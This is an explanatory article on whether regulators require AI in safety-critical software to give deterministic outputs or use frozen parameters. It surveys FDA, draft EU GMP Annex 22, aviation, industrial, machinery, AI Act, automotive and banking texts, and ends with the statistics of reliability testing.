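# Must regulated AI systems be deterministic? Reproducibility and learning in safety-critical software

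## What do "deterministic", "frozen" and "adaptive" mean?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It sets the dose in an infusion pump, moves the control surfaces of an airliner, and stops a factory press when a hand is in the way. Manufacturers usually have to satisfy a regulator or a published standard before they sell it, and the methods for doing this were developed for programs that behave in a fixed way. Engineers run a test, record the result, and expect the test to give the same result a year later, in every copy of the product.

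Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not fit that pattern. Most of them use machine learning, in which a training procedure sets the numbers inside a program by fitting them to examples. Some of these programs give different answers when a user repeats a question. Others could keep learning after they are sold, which would change their behaviour over time. Regulators often prefer software that does neither, and some rules, such as the European Union's draft Annex 22 on AI in the manufacture of medicines, address both behaviours. The two have different causes, although rules and commentary often merge them.

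### Parameters and update rules

A trained model takes an input x, such as an X-ray image or a sensor reading, and computes an output y from x and a set of stored numbers, the parameters θ:

y = f(θ, x)

A simple statistical model may have three or four parameters. A large language model, which generates text by predicting one word or word fragment after another, has billions. If θ stays the same while people use the model, the model is frozen; regulators also use the words "static" and "locked". An adaptive system has a second ingredient, a rule U that changes the parameters during use:

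θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), data(t))

Here t counts the steps of use, and data(t) is whatever the system meets at step t: readings, images, a doctor's corrections.

Manufacturers also change a model's parameters by training, testing and releasing a new version, and the word "update" is best kept for that. A frozen model can go through many updates and stay frozen between them. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* (2019), a discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, blurs this distinction a little. It illustrates adaptation with an algorithm that may produce different outputs from the same inputs before and after a change, but this is also true of a frozen model before and after an update. An adaptive system differs in that it computes the new parameters itself from the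 data at hand, often before anyone has tested them.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

**Deterministic output** means that the same input and internal state always produce the same output. The internal state is everything the system has stored that can affect its next output, including θ.

**Frozen parameters** fix what the system stores over time, but they don't restrict how f computes an answer from θ and x. A language model normally assigns a probability to each possible next word and then picks one at random, so it can answer the same question differently with the same parameters. Numerical effects in the hardware and software can cause smaller differences even without the random choice. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, acknowledges that manufacturers may intend generative AI devices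 to give variable outputs for the same inputs. It describes older, non-generative models as generally reproducible.

**Reproducible training** means that training again on the same data produces the same θ. Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers and shuffles the examples, so two runs produce different models unless the engineers fix those random choices. A model that nobody could rebuild may still be deterministic and frozen in use, because the manufacturer has kept the file that holds θ. The difference matters when someone needs to trace an error to its origin. The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), advises manufacturers to keep training data and model versions traceable, and to check that their data-processing pipelines give consistent and reproducible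 results.

**Predictability** means that small changes in the input have small, foreseeable effects on the output. A deterministic system can still be unpredictable. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates this in *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon* (2016) with a system of equations from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The equations completely determine the path of a point, but two points that start very close together soon end up far apart, and nobody can usefully forecast where either will be. Image classifiers can have a milder form of this problem. FDA's glossary of digital health terms gives the example of a tumour classifier, trained on standardised images, that performs worse when lighting or resolution varies. Such a classifier may give an image file the same label every time but give a slightly darker copy a different label.

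Correctness is something else again. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a neural network that looks for "No Entry" signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, so that the system can warn the crew before they enter a restricted area. The network does not learn in use. If it misses a sign in a given image, it will miss the sign in that image every time. Pai nevertheless assigns the network a probability of failure, which is the sum, over all possible inputs, of the probability of meeting each input that the network gets wrong:

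Pr(failure) = Σ 1[f(x) is wrong] · Pr(x)

The indicator 1[…] equals one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. The only randomness in this formula comes from the inputs, which depend on what images the camera happens to take. A deterministic component can therefore have a failure rate in service, and testing the same image again gives no new information about that rate.

Pai infers that the network is deterministic from the fact that it is static. The inference holds because Pai defines a model as a mathematical mapping, which has exactly one response for each input. It would fail for a program that also draws random numbers. Real kinds of system exist for all four combinations:

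| | Frozen | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | An image classifier that its maker trained before release, such as the runway-sign detector | A monitor whose alarm limit follows a running average of past readings |
| **Varying** | A language model that draws its words at random | A treatment recommender that learns by trial and error and sometimes tries an option at random |

The treatment recommender in FDA's glossary is an example of reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a reward or penalty, and adjusts. It suggests plans for patients with chronic diseases and changes its suggestions as it receives data on how the patients respond. Reinforcement learning also involves exploration, which means trying new choices. If the recommender explores at random, two patients with identical records may get different suggestions on the same day, and a month later the probability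 of each suggestion will also have changed.

### An alarm that adapts and is deterministic

The monitor with a running average is the least familiar combination, so here is an example. An alarm sounds if a reading exceeds the running average by more than 1. The average starts at 8 and, after each reading, moves a tenth of the way towards that reading. In the notation above, θ is the average, f compares x − θ with 1, and U changes θ to θ + 0.1(x − θ). Suppose the sensor repeatedly reads 10.

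| Reading of 10 | Average before the reading | Excess over the average | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8.000 | 2.000 | sounds |
| 2nd | 8.200 | 1.800 | sounds |
| 3rd | 8.380 | 1.620 | sounds |
| 4th | 8.542 | 1.458 | sounds |
| 5th | 8.688 | 1.312 | sounds |
| 6th | 8.819 | 1.181 | sounds |
| 7th | 8.937 | 1.063 | sounds |
| 8th | 9.043 | 0.957 | silent |

Each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the excess at the nth reading is 2 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which first falls below 1 at the eighth reading. A nurse who sees only the readings and the alarm would report that the device treats identical inputs inconsistently, but an engineer who can also see the average would find no inconsistency, because the device's internal state was different at each of the eight readings.

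The engineer can prove this by replay, which means re-running the logged history of states and inputs. Starting the average at 8 and feeding in eight readings of 10 always gives seven alarms and one silence. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey of how computer scientists represent time, calls a system deterministic when its current state and input fix its next state. In any such system, the initial state and the sequence of inputs therefore fix everything that follows, however much the system learns.

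Replay depends on a complete log. Suppose the device failed to record one of the first seven readings. The log then holds seven readings of 10, and replay produces seven alarms, the last at the moment when the real device was silent. For an adaptive system, the investigator needs the starting parameters, the exact versions of f and U, and every input in order, whereas the parameters and the input in question are enough for a frozen deterministic model. If the system draws random numbers, the log must also hold those numbers or the seed the program used to generate them.

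The alarm is adaptive in the sense that matters for safety, because past data change how it judges later data. Someone might object that its formulas never change and the average is only a stored value. Many conventional devices keep running averages, and few people would call them learning systems. But the line between a parameter and a stored value is partly a matter of description. BSI's *Innovation in regulatory approaches to AI*, an excerpt from a white paper by the British standards body and its American counterpart for medical instruments, separates rules-based systems from "locked" and continuously learning ones, and suggests that regulators can generally treat rules-based systems like traditional software. The alarm is rules-based, although it also changes in use.

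### FDA's definition of a "locked" algorithm

According to a footnote in the 2019 discussion paper, an algorithm is locked if identical inputs always produce identical results and if using the algorithm doesn't alter it. The definition requires both frozen parameters and identical outputs for identical inputs.

Joining them puts very different systems under one label, "not locked". The adaptive alarm is not locked, because its average moves and its response to a reading of 10 changes. A frozen language model that draws its words at random is not locked either, although nothing in it changes with use. The two systems call for different precautions. Running the same question many times shows how much the language model's answers vary. Repeating a reading on the alarm would mostly measure the effect of the test itself, since every test reading moves the average.

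FDA itself was inconsistent about which of the two properties makes an algorithm "locked". In the main text of the paper, FDA describes locked algorithms only as those that give the same result for the same input. In the public statement announcing the paper, FDA described them only as algorithms that "don't continually adapt or learn every time the algorithm is used". The frozen language model is therefore locked according to the statement but not according to the main text. The inconsistency mattered little in 2019, because the paper's examples of locked algorithms are look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers, which normally have both properties.

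Generative models have since made it clear that a frozen model can give different outputs for the same input. FDA's glossary, an educational resource without legal force, still describes a locked model as one that gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. The reason it gives is that nobody can update the model's parameters or configuration, which explains why the model does not change but not why repeated runs would agree. The glossary contrasts locked models with continual learning, and a frozen model with varying outputs fits neither entry.

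### Lee's argument that determinism belongs to models

The nurse and the engineer disagreed about the alarm because they counted different things as its input. Lee generalizes from such disagreements in *Determinism* (2021), arguing that determinism is a property of models and not of physical systems. "Model" has a broader meaning here than in machine learning and includes any description people use to reason about a thing, such as an equation, a circuit diagram or a computer program.

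Lee's *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) distinguishes a program from the chip that runs it. A program is a description of what electrons in a chip should do, and it is deterministic if it allows exactly one behaviour, given the inputs. The chip may not behave as described, since it can overheat or lose power, and a stray alpha particle can flip a bit in its memory. So an engineer who calls a device deterministic is claiming both that the description allows one behaviour and that the device matches the description very reliably.

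Whether the description allows only one behaviour depends on which inputs it includes. Lee gives the example of a program that receives data while it runs, where the arrival time may affect the result. If arrival time is one of the inputs, the program may be deterministic; if it is not, even a simple program may not be. Similarly, an investigator who has logged the random numbers in a language model can treat them as an input and write y = f(θ, x, r), which is deterministic apart from the numerical effects already mentioned. The patient who types a question has no access to r and sees answers that vary.

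Whether two runs match depends just as much on which output is compared. IMDRF notes that one model can produce several kinds of output, such as a thermometer that may report degrees, a category such as "normal" or "fever", or a positive or negative result for fever. Two runs that yield 36.81 and 36.82 degrees give different temperatures but the same category. A rule that requires identical outputs therefore needs to specify which outputs an inspector should compare, and which inputs and stored values have to be the same.

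The scope of Lee's point is debatable. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), a safety-engineering paper, agrees that modellers can choose whether to describe ordinary, large-scale systems as deterministic or probabilistic, but it regards randomness as inherent in systems close to the physical limits of determinism. One could also call the distinction pedantic, since digital chips, as Lee says, perform the same logical function billions of times a second for years without a fault. Calling a look-up table deterministic does no harm, but the shorthand becomes misleading when people can reasonably disagree about what the inputs are, as they can with sampling and adaptive systems.

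In the 2016 talk, Lee recommends using deterministic descriptions wherever possible and abandoning them only where complexity or lack of knowledge makes that necessary. A deterministic description specifies exactly which behaviour is correct, so engineers can test a product against it and recognise faults. One of the slides' examples of complexity is a deep neural network. Pai's runway-sign detector fits Lee's advice because, although its network computes deterministically, the useful description of its safety is still a probability.

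### The vocabulary of assurance

Engineers and regulators have a settled vocabulary for showing that software is safe, and the alarm can illustrate it.

The **intended use** is the manufacturer's statement of what a product is for, who it is for and in what circumstances. FDA treats a move from adult patients to children, or from aiding a diagnosis to making one, as a change related to intended use. Suppose the alarm's intended use is to warn nurses when a patient is getting worse.

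**Verification** checks that a product meets its written design requirements. A tester who feeds in eight readings of 10 and finds seven alarms and a silence has verified that part of the design. **Validation** checks that the product serves its intended use, and here the alarm has a weakness. If the readings climb from 8 by 0.09 at a time, the average follows closely enough that the excess never reaches 1. After a hundred readings the patient is at 17 and the alarm has stayed silent, exactly as designed. (Machine-learning practitioners also say "validation" for the stage at which they compare and tune candidate models. FDA avoids that usage, because the word has a specific regulatory definition.)

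**Change control** is the procedure by which a manufacturer records, assesses, tests and approves each change before it goes into use. If the manufacturer made the average move by a twentieth of the gap instead of a tenth, the alarm would detect slower climbs, and it would sound fourteen times instead of seven at a steady reading of 10. The manufacturer would put that change through change control, but not the average's movement from 8 to 9.04, although that movement also alters which readings set off the alarm.

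A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for a frozen version of the alarm could be based on tests with the average held at 8. For the adaptive version, it would have to cover every value the average might reach in service and the sequences of readings that could lead to those values.

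## Which rules demand determinism or a frozen model?

The texts that govern safety-critical software differ widely in legal force. An EU regulation binds manufacturers directly. Guidance explains how a regulator expects them to meet a binding rule. A technical standard is voluntary until a law, a contract or a regulator relies on it. Few of these texts mention determinism, and the most explicit is a draft on manufacturing medicines.

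Medicine factories must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules on premises, staff, records and testing. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, a network of medicines inspectorates from inside and outside the EU, opened a consultation on Annex 22, which would add guidance on AI to the EU's GMP guidelines.

### The scope of draft Annex 22

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models that are trained on data and used in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must meet two conditions.

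The draft annex requires a model to be static, which its glossary equates with frozen. Models that keep learning automatically fall outside the annex and "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

The model also has to be deterministic, which the draft defines as giving identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, models with a "probabilistic output", which might answer identical inputs differently, should not be used in critical applications either, nor should generative AI or large language models.

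This is clearer than FDA's definition of a locked algorithm, which used one word for both properties, but the wording still leaves some gaps. The output condition mentions inputs but not internal state, so an adaptive model whose parameters changed between two identical inputs could fail both conditions, even if engineers could replay every step. "Probabilistic output" is also ambiguous. A classifier that rates a vial as 93% likely to be defective outputs a probability, but it may give exactly that figure every time it receives the same input. Its output would then be deterministic by the draft's definition, and elsewhere the draft calls for manufacturers to log confidence scores of this kind.

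The exclusion of language models has a similar problem, because it doesn't follow from the two conditions, even though the draft introduces it with "Following the above". A manufacturer can set a language model to choose the most likely word every time, which removes the random draw. If the model then gave identical outputs in practice, it would meet both conditions, but the draft would still exclude it by name.

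The draft allows updates. It puts the model, the system around it and the manufacturing process under change control, and a manufacturer who changes any of them must evaluate whether to retest the model. Manufacturers should also monitor the model's performance and any drift in its input data. They may use generative AI in non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that its outputs are suitable.

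The inspection of filled vials and syringes easily fits these conditions. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from the drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, describes this application. Conventional inspection software often rejects many good units, and deep-learning image classifiers can reduce these false rejects. A frozen classifier can do this while giving the same result for the same image every time.

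Neither condition protects against a model that is consistently wrong. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client used an AI tool to propose a risk class for deviations, which are departures from the approved manufacturing process. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, the deviation records lacked the words it relied on, such as "sterile", and it rated every deviation medium or low, although some should have been high. Quality staff approved each classification because it looked plausible, and they found the error only when they compared a few months of results by site. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site missing from its training data. A deterministic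 tool could have made the same mistake. The draft addresses this problem in its clauses on intended use and on monitoring the inputs.

### Is the annex binding?

IFPMA argues that EU annexes amount to regulation and not just guidance. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* calls the texts guidelines, which is formally correct, but IFPMA is close to right about their effect. EU law obliges manufacturers to comply with GMP, and inspectors judge compliance by the guidelines. A manufacturer could in principle propose another way to reach the same standard, but the wording "should not be used" leaves little room to argue for one to an inspector. The effect may also reach beyond the EU, since factories elsewhere must meet EU GMP to export to the EU, and IFPMA expects that other PIC/S members may adopt the text.

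### Industry's objections

In October 2025 the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), a professional association, asked the drafters to remove the exclusions. It wanted the annex to state what regulators expect of adaptive models, models with varying outputs and generative AI, so that manufacturers could use them in critical applications with suitable controls (ISPE, 2025).

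ISPE's best argument is that the draft leaves the meaning of "critical" unclear. The prohibition depends on whether an application has a "direct impact" on safety, quality or data integrity, but the draft does not explain what makes an impact direct. ISPE expects cautious companies to read the phrase broadly and avoid AI even where regulators might not have objected. It also considers the division into critical and non-critical too crude, and points to an international guidance document that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality.

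ISPE also argues that manufacturers can measure the reliability of models whose outputs vary. Its list of measures includes the Brier score, which compares a model's predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. If a model gives each vial in a large group a 90% chance of being defective, about 90% of them should be defective. This is a reasonable argument that models with varying outputs can be tested, although a good average score does not show how a model will perform on a particular batch.

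The argument for adaptive models is weaker. ISPE mentions "self-validating models" as a future technology but does not explain how a model could validate itself. It also conflates the requirement for a static model with the requirement for deterministic output. It objects that the annex restricts critical applications to static models, then lists language models among the technologies this excludes. But language models are normally static in use, so regulators could admit them by relaxing only the output requirement, without accepting models that keep learning in use.

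Before the draft appeared, EFPIA, the European drug makers' federation, had argued in *Application of AI in a GMP / Manufacturing environment* (2024) that existing procedures for risk assessment, validation and change control could manage the new risks. The paper treated learning in use as one factor in a risk assessment, along with the intended use and the degree of human intervention. Under that approach, a model that learns in use would need more evidence but would not be excluded just because it learns.

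Some critics compare AI with the people it assists. Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, asks whether regulators are applying the same standard to both. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that drug makers routinely validate methods that vary, such as tests that measure a drug's potency on living cells, and that they manage variation between operators through training, procedures and monitoring. Drapeau argues that validation requires manufacturers to know the sources of variation and keep them within bounds, and that it has never required literal determinism.

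Drapeau does not conclude that generative AI is therefore ready for critical decisions. Its outputs vary, the drug maker may be unable to inspect its training data, and its confidence signals may not match its factual accuracy. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers may also change it on its own schedule, so the drug maker cannot be sure that the model is frozen, even though it does not learn from use. The industry is also divided. An article in ISPE's own magazine describes generative AI and large language models as unsuitable for critical GMP decisions.

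The static condition currently restricts manufacturers less than the output condition does. According to IFPMA, most current manufacturing applications already use locked algorithms, and learning in use is a "potential future strength". The static condition therefore excludes little that factories do now. The output condition, however, excludes from critical work a technology that companies already want to use.

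### The reconsideration and the draft's status

The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments. The agency's inspectors then reopened the question of the exclusions and held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with a public day for experts to present evidence and a closed day for the drafting group to review it. According to the workshop announcement, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the comments suggested support for allowing technologies such as generative AI, and the drafters wanted advice on guardrails, which are measures that prevent, detect or contain bad outputs.

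The drafters asked the experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and how a manufacturer should validate a model that adapts. They also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. The announcement groups "dynamic, adaptive and probabilistic models" together and gives generative AI and language models as the examples, which merges the two conditions as ISPE did.

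EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns the main presentations on all six topics to speakers from industry associations, whose members want to use the technology. An EFPIA speaker leads the topic on adaptive and probabilistic models. EMA also invited academics and other regulators.

Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors group, described the possible change in an interview, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026). The drafting group was to decide whether the text could focus less on whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic, and more on its impact on patients and products and how to reduce the risk. A language model that suggests search terms would then face fewer demands than a deterministic classifier that releases batches for sale. The drafters would still need to specify what evidence a manufacturer must supply when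 a model's outputs vary, and what further evidence is needed when the model learns.

In February 2026, EMA expected Annex 22 to be published by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, put publication in early 2027. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the Commission a final text. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft when Bhandari wrote about it on 4 November 2026. Inspectors therefore cannot yet enforce its exclusions, and its drafters are reconsidering them.

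The US FDA has not proposed similar exclusions. According to Drapeau, its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development and manufacturing proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use.

### Aviation

The main standard for software on aircraft is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as one way, but not the only way, to comply with their binding airworthiness rules.

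None of DO-178C's objectives requires identical outputs for identical inputs, although engineers often describe the standard as requiring determinism. Developers have to write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code, and test the code against the requirements. For the most critical software, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can independently change the result. Reviewers check for uninitialised variables, conflicts between tasks and excessive running time, all of which can make a program behave differently from one run to the next. Software that passes these checks will usually be deterministic as a result.

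An earlier edition, DO-178B, did use the word "deterministic", but only for tools engineers use on the ground, not for the software that flies. Developers could qualify a software tool, such as a code generator, only if it was deterministic, meaning that it produced the same output from the same input in the same environment.

DO-178C doesn't expressly prohibit software that changes its parameters in flight either. Engineers could write the adaptive alarm's update rule as a requirement and test it like any other. A neural network that kept training in flight would be much harder to approve, because nobody could write requirements in advance for behaviour it hadn't yet learned. The approval also covers an identified version of the software, and the developer must assess and verify every later change.

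The explicit limits on learning are in newer documents about AI. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, covers only offline learning, in which training finishes before approval and the model is then frozen. The paper leaves learning in operation for later work and does not permanently ban it. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation, NPA 2025-07, on more formal guidance for trustworthy AI.

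The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, also from 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes learning before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to learn in operation. The FAA expects the two to need different assurance methods. The roadmap is a plan for future work and imposes no requirements on applicants.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, is preparing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for developing AI-based aviation products. Its first issue focuses on models trained offline. The standard was still a draft in October 2026, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

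Aviation's conditions therefore apply to the model's parameters, not its outputs. The runway-sign detector that Pai analysed meets them because its network does not learn in use. EASA's guidance would not exclude a frozen model just because its outputs had a small, well-understood variation, but the applicant would still have to show that the variation was safe.

### Industrial and railway safety

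IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure rises too high. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. For each level, tables in the 2010 edition recommend some software techniques and advise against others.

The standard has a reputation for banning AI because of two entries in these tables. From SIL 2 upwards, it does not recommend "artificial intelligence – fault correction" or "dynamic reconfiguration". Both entries are narrower than they sound. The first means using AI to work out how a system should respond to its own faults. The second means moving software functions onto whatever hardware still works after part of the system fails. A frozen neural network that detects people near a robot does neither, and a model that adjusts its parameters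 to new data is not necessarily performing dynamic reconfiguration.

"Not recommended" also doesn't mean prohibited. A developer who uses such a technique has to justify it in the safety planning and agree the justification with the assessor. The rest of the standard is a larger obstacle to machine learning, because it assumes that developers can specify the software's behaviour and verify the design against that specification. IEC 61508 lists predictable behaviour among the properties of a good software design. Deterministic output helps make behaviour predictable but doesn't guarantee it, as the Lorenz equations show.

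ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, sorts AI technologies into three classes. Developers can assess Class I technologies with existing functional-safety standards. Class II technologies need additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. The report also separates uses by how much they affect safety, so a model that makes safety decisions itself needs more scrutiny than one that engineers use during development. Technical reports contain no requirements, so this one cannot require determinism or a frozen model. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

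EN 50128, the 2011 European standard for railway software, contains a stricter version of the IEC 61508 tables. It advises against AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration from SIL 1 upwards. EN 50716 succeeded it in 2023. Like those in IEC 61508, the entries discourage software that repairs or rearranges itself during operation, but they do not address whether a frozen model gives identical outputs.

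### Machinery that evolves

The EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027. It allows for machines that learn, with a special category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and for machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers cannot certify these products themselves and must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

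The regulation allows such behaviour under certain conditions. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer's risk assessment must set limits for the safety functions, and any changes the machine makes to its own settings or rules, including during a learning phase, must stay within them. The machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

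The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A literal reading excludes frozen models, but a broader one covers any safety function developed through machine learning, because its behaviour evolved during training. Under the broader reading, the makers of a camera system that stops a saw when it detects a hand need a notified body even if the model is frozen and deterministic. The literal reading fits the words better and reserves the extra scrutiny for products that change in use. The safety argument for the broader reading is that a frozen model can also fail on inputs that its training did not cover.

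Neither reading requires determinism. If a safety system's outputs varied slightly across repeated runs, its maker would have to show that the machine stayed within its limits every time.

### Adaptiveness and feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a binding regulation for AI across most sectors, defines an AI system as one that, among other features, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's recitals explain adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system's behaviour change during use. The word "may" means that a frozen model can also be an AI system. The glossary of draft Annex 22 uses the same definition, as ISPE noticed, but the draft covers only models that do not adapt.

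The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Consistent performance does not require identical outputs. A model that misses 2% of defects every month has consistent accuracy, even if it misses different defects when someone runs the same images again.

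Article 15 also covers systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from. For example, a system might help inspectors choose which machines to check and then learn from the faults they find. If it begins by favouring older machines, inspectors will find more faults in them, partly because they check them more often. The system may then learn to favour older machines even more. By requiring developers to address this risk, the Act accepts that high-risk systems may learn in use. It also has provisions for changes that a provider has determined in advance.

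These duties do not apply yet. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor to the drug industry, says they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

### Road vehicles and banks

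Rules for road vehicles concentrate on software updates. UN Regulation No. 156, which is binding in the EU and elsewhere, requires car makers to run a system for managing updates. They must identify the software versions that matter for a vehicle's approval and assess whether an update affects that approval. The regulation does not require deterministic software or prohibit learning in use, but if each vehicle changed its own driving software, the car maker would have trouble stating which version any vehicle was running.

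Banks use models to estimate, for instance, how likely a borrower is to default. Under SR 11-7, the guidance that US banking supervisors issued in 2011, banks had to validate their models, monitor them, and compare their predictions with what later happened. Many financial models use random simulation, so their results can differ slightly between runs. The guidance did not treat that as a defect in itself and focused on whether a model was sound for its purpose and whether the bank understood its limitations. A bank can absorb many small errors and correct a bad estimate later, unlike a system that misses an obstacle on a runway. Even so, the banking guidance shows that supervisors can oversee models closely without requiring identical outputs.

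### How the texts compare

Of the twelve texts in the table, only draft Annex 22 requires deterministic output as such. It also requires a frozen model. Two aviation documents, EASA's concept paper and the draft ED-324/ARP6983, do the same by covering only models trained offline.

| Text | Status | Deterministic output | Frozen parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GMP Annex 22 | Draft guideline, under reconsideration | Required in critical applications | Required in critical applications |
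| DO-178C | Standard that regulators accept | Not required by name, but its checks favour it | Not required by name, but approval covers an identified version |
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance | Not required | Required for models within its scope |
| FAA AI roadmap | Plan for future work | Not required | Not required; separates "learned" from "learning" AI |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft standard | Not required | Required for models within its scope |
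| IEC 61508 | Standard | Not required; lists predictability as a desirable property | Not required; advises against dynamic reconfiguration from SIL 2 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report without requirements | Not required | Not required |
| EN 50128 | Railway standard, since succeeded by EN 50716 | Not required | Not required; advises against dynamic reconfiguration from SIL 1 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding, applies from 20 January 2027 | Not required | Not required; learning must stay within set limits |
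| EU AI Act | Binding, high-risk duties apply from December 2027 | Not required; accuracy must be consistent | Not required; developers must address feedback loops |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Binding where adopted | Not required | Not required; car makers must manage updates |
| SR 11-7 | US banking guidance of 2011 | Not required | Not required; banks had to validate and monitor models |

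## Why would a regulator want identical outputs for identical inputs?

Only draft Annex 22 requires identical outputs outright, but the preference for them is older than the draft. One good reason for it is that test results carry over to actual use. If a deterministic infusion pump computes the right dose for a patient record in the laboratory, it will compute the same dose for that record at every bedside, provided its internal state is the same. A pump whose outputs vary might pass the test and get the same record wrong a week later.

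Determinism also lets accident investigators reproduce a failure by rerunning the software on the recorded input, then change one thing at a time until they find the cause. Once they fix the fault, a single clean run on the same input shows that this failure is gone.

Regulators also need to know that the product in use is the product they approved. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes aviation's strict approach. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires developers to trace code back to requirements as well as requirements to code, and code that no requirement explains counts against them even if it works correctly. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools that engineers use to build and check the software. If a tool changes, its developer has to analyse the effects and requalify the affected parts. When output is deterministic, an inspector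 has a simple way to check for changes in the product, which is to run some reference inputs and compare the outputs with those on file, since any mismatch means that something has changed.

Finally, identical outputs ensure that like cases get like treatment. Suppose two patients with identical records receive different doses only because the software used a different random number for each. Their doctor cannot give either patient a reason for the difference, and a hospital would find it hard to defend, even if both doses were medically acceptable.

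### What clean tests can show

Testers can rarely try every input, so they draw a sample and reason from it statistically. Suppose that each test has the same probability p of failing, and that the tests are independent. The probability that all n tests are clean is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a long clean run would be very surprising. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains, called the 95% upper bound, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

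p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests.

The calculation also depends on how people run the tests. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists two assumptions behind such claims. The testers must recognise every failure and raise no false alarms, and each test case must be as likely to appear in testing as in real use.

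### The limit for very high reliability

Bounds of 1 in 1,000 are useful for many products, but aviation needs far lower ones. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this target is less extreme than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

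To support that target with the 3/n rule, testers would need 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would cut that to about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Testers would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would still give a poor estimate of the failure rate.

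They did find an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to about 16 months. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot run inputs much faster than the computer would receive them in use.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

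t₀ / (t₀ + t)

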